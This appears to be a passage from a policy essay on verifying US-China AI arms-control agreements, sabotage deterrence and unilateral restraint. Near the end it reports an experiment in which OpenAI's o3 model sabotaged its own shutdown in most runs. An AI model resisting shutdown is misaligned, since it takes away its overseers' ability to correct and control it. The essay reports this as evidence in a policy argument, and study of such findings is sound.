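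These dates depend on inputs that Gan calls illustrative, so they are not forecasts, and nobody knows how much either government would give up for control over the future. The model leaves out false alarms. It also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulation a leader overtaken during the pause still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. The benefits of a pause are just as uncertain. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe, but a 79% chance if it can't. The most robust result is that the time to respond falls as chips accumulate, so an agreement that works at first may need stricter monitoring later.

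### What inspectors could check

Gan's cost of monitoring includes money and effort but not the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that this risk may be the bigger obstacle.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country is using its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material. The table combines their findings with some likely risks to secrecy.

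| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating data centres from satellites and with spies | Large sites, though perhaps not hidden or scattered ones | The watching country's sources and methods | In use, but incomplete |
| Tracking chips | Chips missing from the declared stock | Where chips are, including military ones | Inspectors could count them now, but remote tracking needs more secure chips |
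| Monitoring large computations | Training runs above an agreed size | Models, data and code, if safeguards fail | Mostly years away |
| Inspecting sites | Undeclared chips, or chips leaving a declared site | The layout of the site and other work done there | Usable now if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach that enough people know about | Other secrets that the staff know | Usable now, with uncertain results |

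Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips from the start. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones without records. A chip's response times to servers in different places could also show roughly where it is, but a thief who extracted its secret key could fake the responses. Military data centres are an even bigger problem because a government may refuse to let anyone in, and its rival then can't rule out a secret programme there.

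Monitoring what the chips do is harder still. Under one approach, each data centre would keep a register of its work. Inspectors would rerun samples on computers that both sides trust, and power meters would help show whether the register accounted for all the chips. Some work would remain unexplained. If a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips could account for 95% of their time, the missing 5% would be equivalent to 500 chips running non-stop, probably too few to train a leading model. Across a hundred such sites, the gap would be equivalent to 50,000 chips. Engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so small gaps could add up to a serious breach.

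Features built into the chips could record their computations and leave less room for error. But Beijing would have to either trust features in chips that American companies design or replace the chips.

A simpler idea is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the equipment without seeing any code, so the inspections would reveal as little as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant did. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

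Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state programme to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk, and so would an American with a security clearance. Whistleblowing works best when a programme employs many people who don't all support it.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until the technology improves substantially. In February 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) still described the tools for verifying what AI systems can do as "relatively nascent". Scher and Thiergart note that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, but China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that access is what it would least like to offer.

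### Limiting development or banning particular uses

A limit on development stops a country from building more capable models. A ban on a use lets the country build them but forbids, for example, using them to attack the other side's nuclear command systems. Limits on development are much easier to verify, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models. Once such a model exists, nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy, since the files of a large model take up only about a terabyte.

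Bans on particular uses require less sacrifice, which is why Biden and Xi could agree in Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a government can prepare a banned use on a group of chips too small for satellites to detect. Gompert and Saunders could assume that a country would know when somebody had attacked its satellites or networks, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make it much harder for a victim to tell who attacked it, and that an aggressor who doesn't expect to be caught has little to fear.

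Washington and Beijing would therefore find it easiest to make the promises that are hardest to check. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers and arms control specialists to work together on ways to detect military AI risks. They also want the two countries to have reliable lines of communication before they deploy autonomous weapons. Both proposals are sensible, but lines of communication can't show whether the other government is keeping a promise.

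Limits on development weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run that once took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself, perhaps by regularly interviewing leading scientists about their work.

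A precise limit may also miss the real danger. Researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether fixed "red lines" were useful. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. A cap on chips is easy to define, but a small model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. A ban on "uncontrollable AI" would describe the danger better, but the two governments might never agree on what it covers.

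### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. The sabotage could involve secretly corrupting a training run, hacking the data centre or, at worst, bombing it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea and argue that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a system of deterrence.

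The attraction is that neither government has to trust the other or sign anything. Each holds back because it expects its project to fail.

The main objection, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if companies learn to protect the data centres from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile strike remains. That would be very unstable, because bombing a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers.

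It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, how strongly a country would respond to a strike on its data centres, or whether the scientists inside would be lawful targets. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a training run that could produce superintelligence may look much like one that couldn't, so a frightened government might attack the wrong project or act too late.

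Sabotage doesn't avoid the problem of verification either, because a government can't disable a project it doesn't know about. The threat is therefore weakest against secret projects. It also makes inspections less attractive, since a country that declared all its data centres would be giving its rival a list of targets. And a government that wanted to be ready to sabotage the other's AI would probably hack into its networks in advance. American officials would find it hard to distinguish that from the Volt Typhoon intrusions they already fear.

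### Unilateral signals of restraint

Patell and Guest start from the opposite worry, that China might attack first because it fears what a much stronger United States would do with AI. They suggest that the United States reassure its rivals through restraint, by which they mean a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. This would not require the United States to slow its AI development.

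Some proposed measures are fairly modest. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. A bolder option is to keep many American AI chips in another country. American companies could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

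Patell and Guest raise the main objection themselves. If AI could make one country dominant, the gains from breaking the promise could exceed almost any penalty. An aggressive government would also have more to gain by waiting than a peaceful one, so it would be more eager to avoid an early attack and would willingly make the same gestures. One-off sacrifices therefore can't provide the kind of reassuring signal that Kydd described. Even the chips abroad might not be enough, because a government that expected AI to bring it trillions of dollars could afford to lose $100 billion worth of hardware.

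A second difficulty is that intentions change. China might believe the current US president and still worry about the next one, or about how suddenly gaining dominance would change either of them.

Patell and Guest reply that China probably won't be sure that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state, so a small increase in Beijing's confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. This is a fair defence of modest signals, but such signals would do little about the danger of an AI accident, because both countries would still be racing.

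### Whether China would exploit an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Washington should reject AI arms control altogether. They say Beijing favours it because American companies would have to obey a treaty while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it, and because China is behind in both models and chips and so benefits if everyone else slows down. They would deny China chips, software and expertise and develop American AI as fast as possible.

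Dodge and Hochberg consider inspection almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing attack and help design a protein on the same day without any visible change. This is a strong argument against relying on bans on particular uses, but a much weaker one against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips for months. They also say computing power can't be inspected, yet they want Washington to use export controls on the same chips, including those already in use. Smuggling and foreign cloud services would make a count of China's chips less accurate, but they also weaken export controls.

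The verification proposals assume that either side might cheat, so the claim that China would do so doesn't by itself refute them. Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would work against a state determined to hide a breach. But states could probably evade the methods based on chips and sensors, so Dodge and Hochberg would be right to oppose a treaty that depended on them today. They are also right that the rule of law makes cheating harder for the United States. A free press probably adds to this imbalance, because a secret American programme would be likely to leak sooner than a Chinese one. Any fair agreement would therefore need more reliable ways to detect cheating than leaks.

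Their historical evidence suggests that countries can detect a violation and still fail to respond, which is a different lesson from the one they draw. They write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to stop it. The United States was also slow to respond when it took five years to leave the INF Treaty. In Gan's example, the leader has at most twelve months, and better sensors would not help a government that spent those months debating what to do.

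The argument that China would gain from a slowdown depends on who slows down. China could catch up if only American companies slowed down. If both countries paused and kept to it, China would remain in second place, so a Chinese government that wanted to overtake the United States might well refuse to sign. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that China would sign and cheat, in which case the agreement would again depend on inspection.

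Their alternative also has a serious weakness. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They say controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important. They also say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, but they stand by its ideas. If they take the evidence seriously, they should accept that a faster American programme could itself be dangerous and that keeping chips from China would not make American models safer.

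Chinese leaders call for international rules on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour, but even they describe the plan as being about cooperation, governance and sharing technology. Such a plan would spread AI more widely without slowing it down. Baker and colleagues report that China's government had retreated from stricter safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security.

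Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS have suggested measures, such as comparing safety tests and listing unacceptable uses, that would leave both countries free to build better models. Chinese officials may suspect that a pause is meant to preserve the American lead. Beijing already refuses to cap its nuclear warheads partly out of a similar suspicion, and a verified pause would also require it to open its data centres to inspectors.
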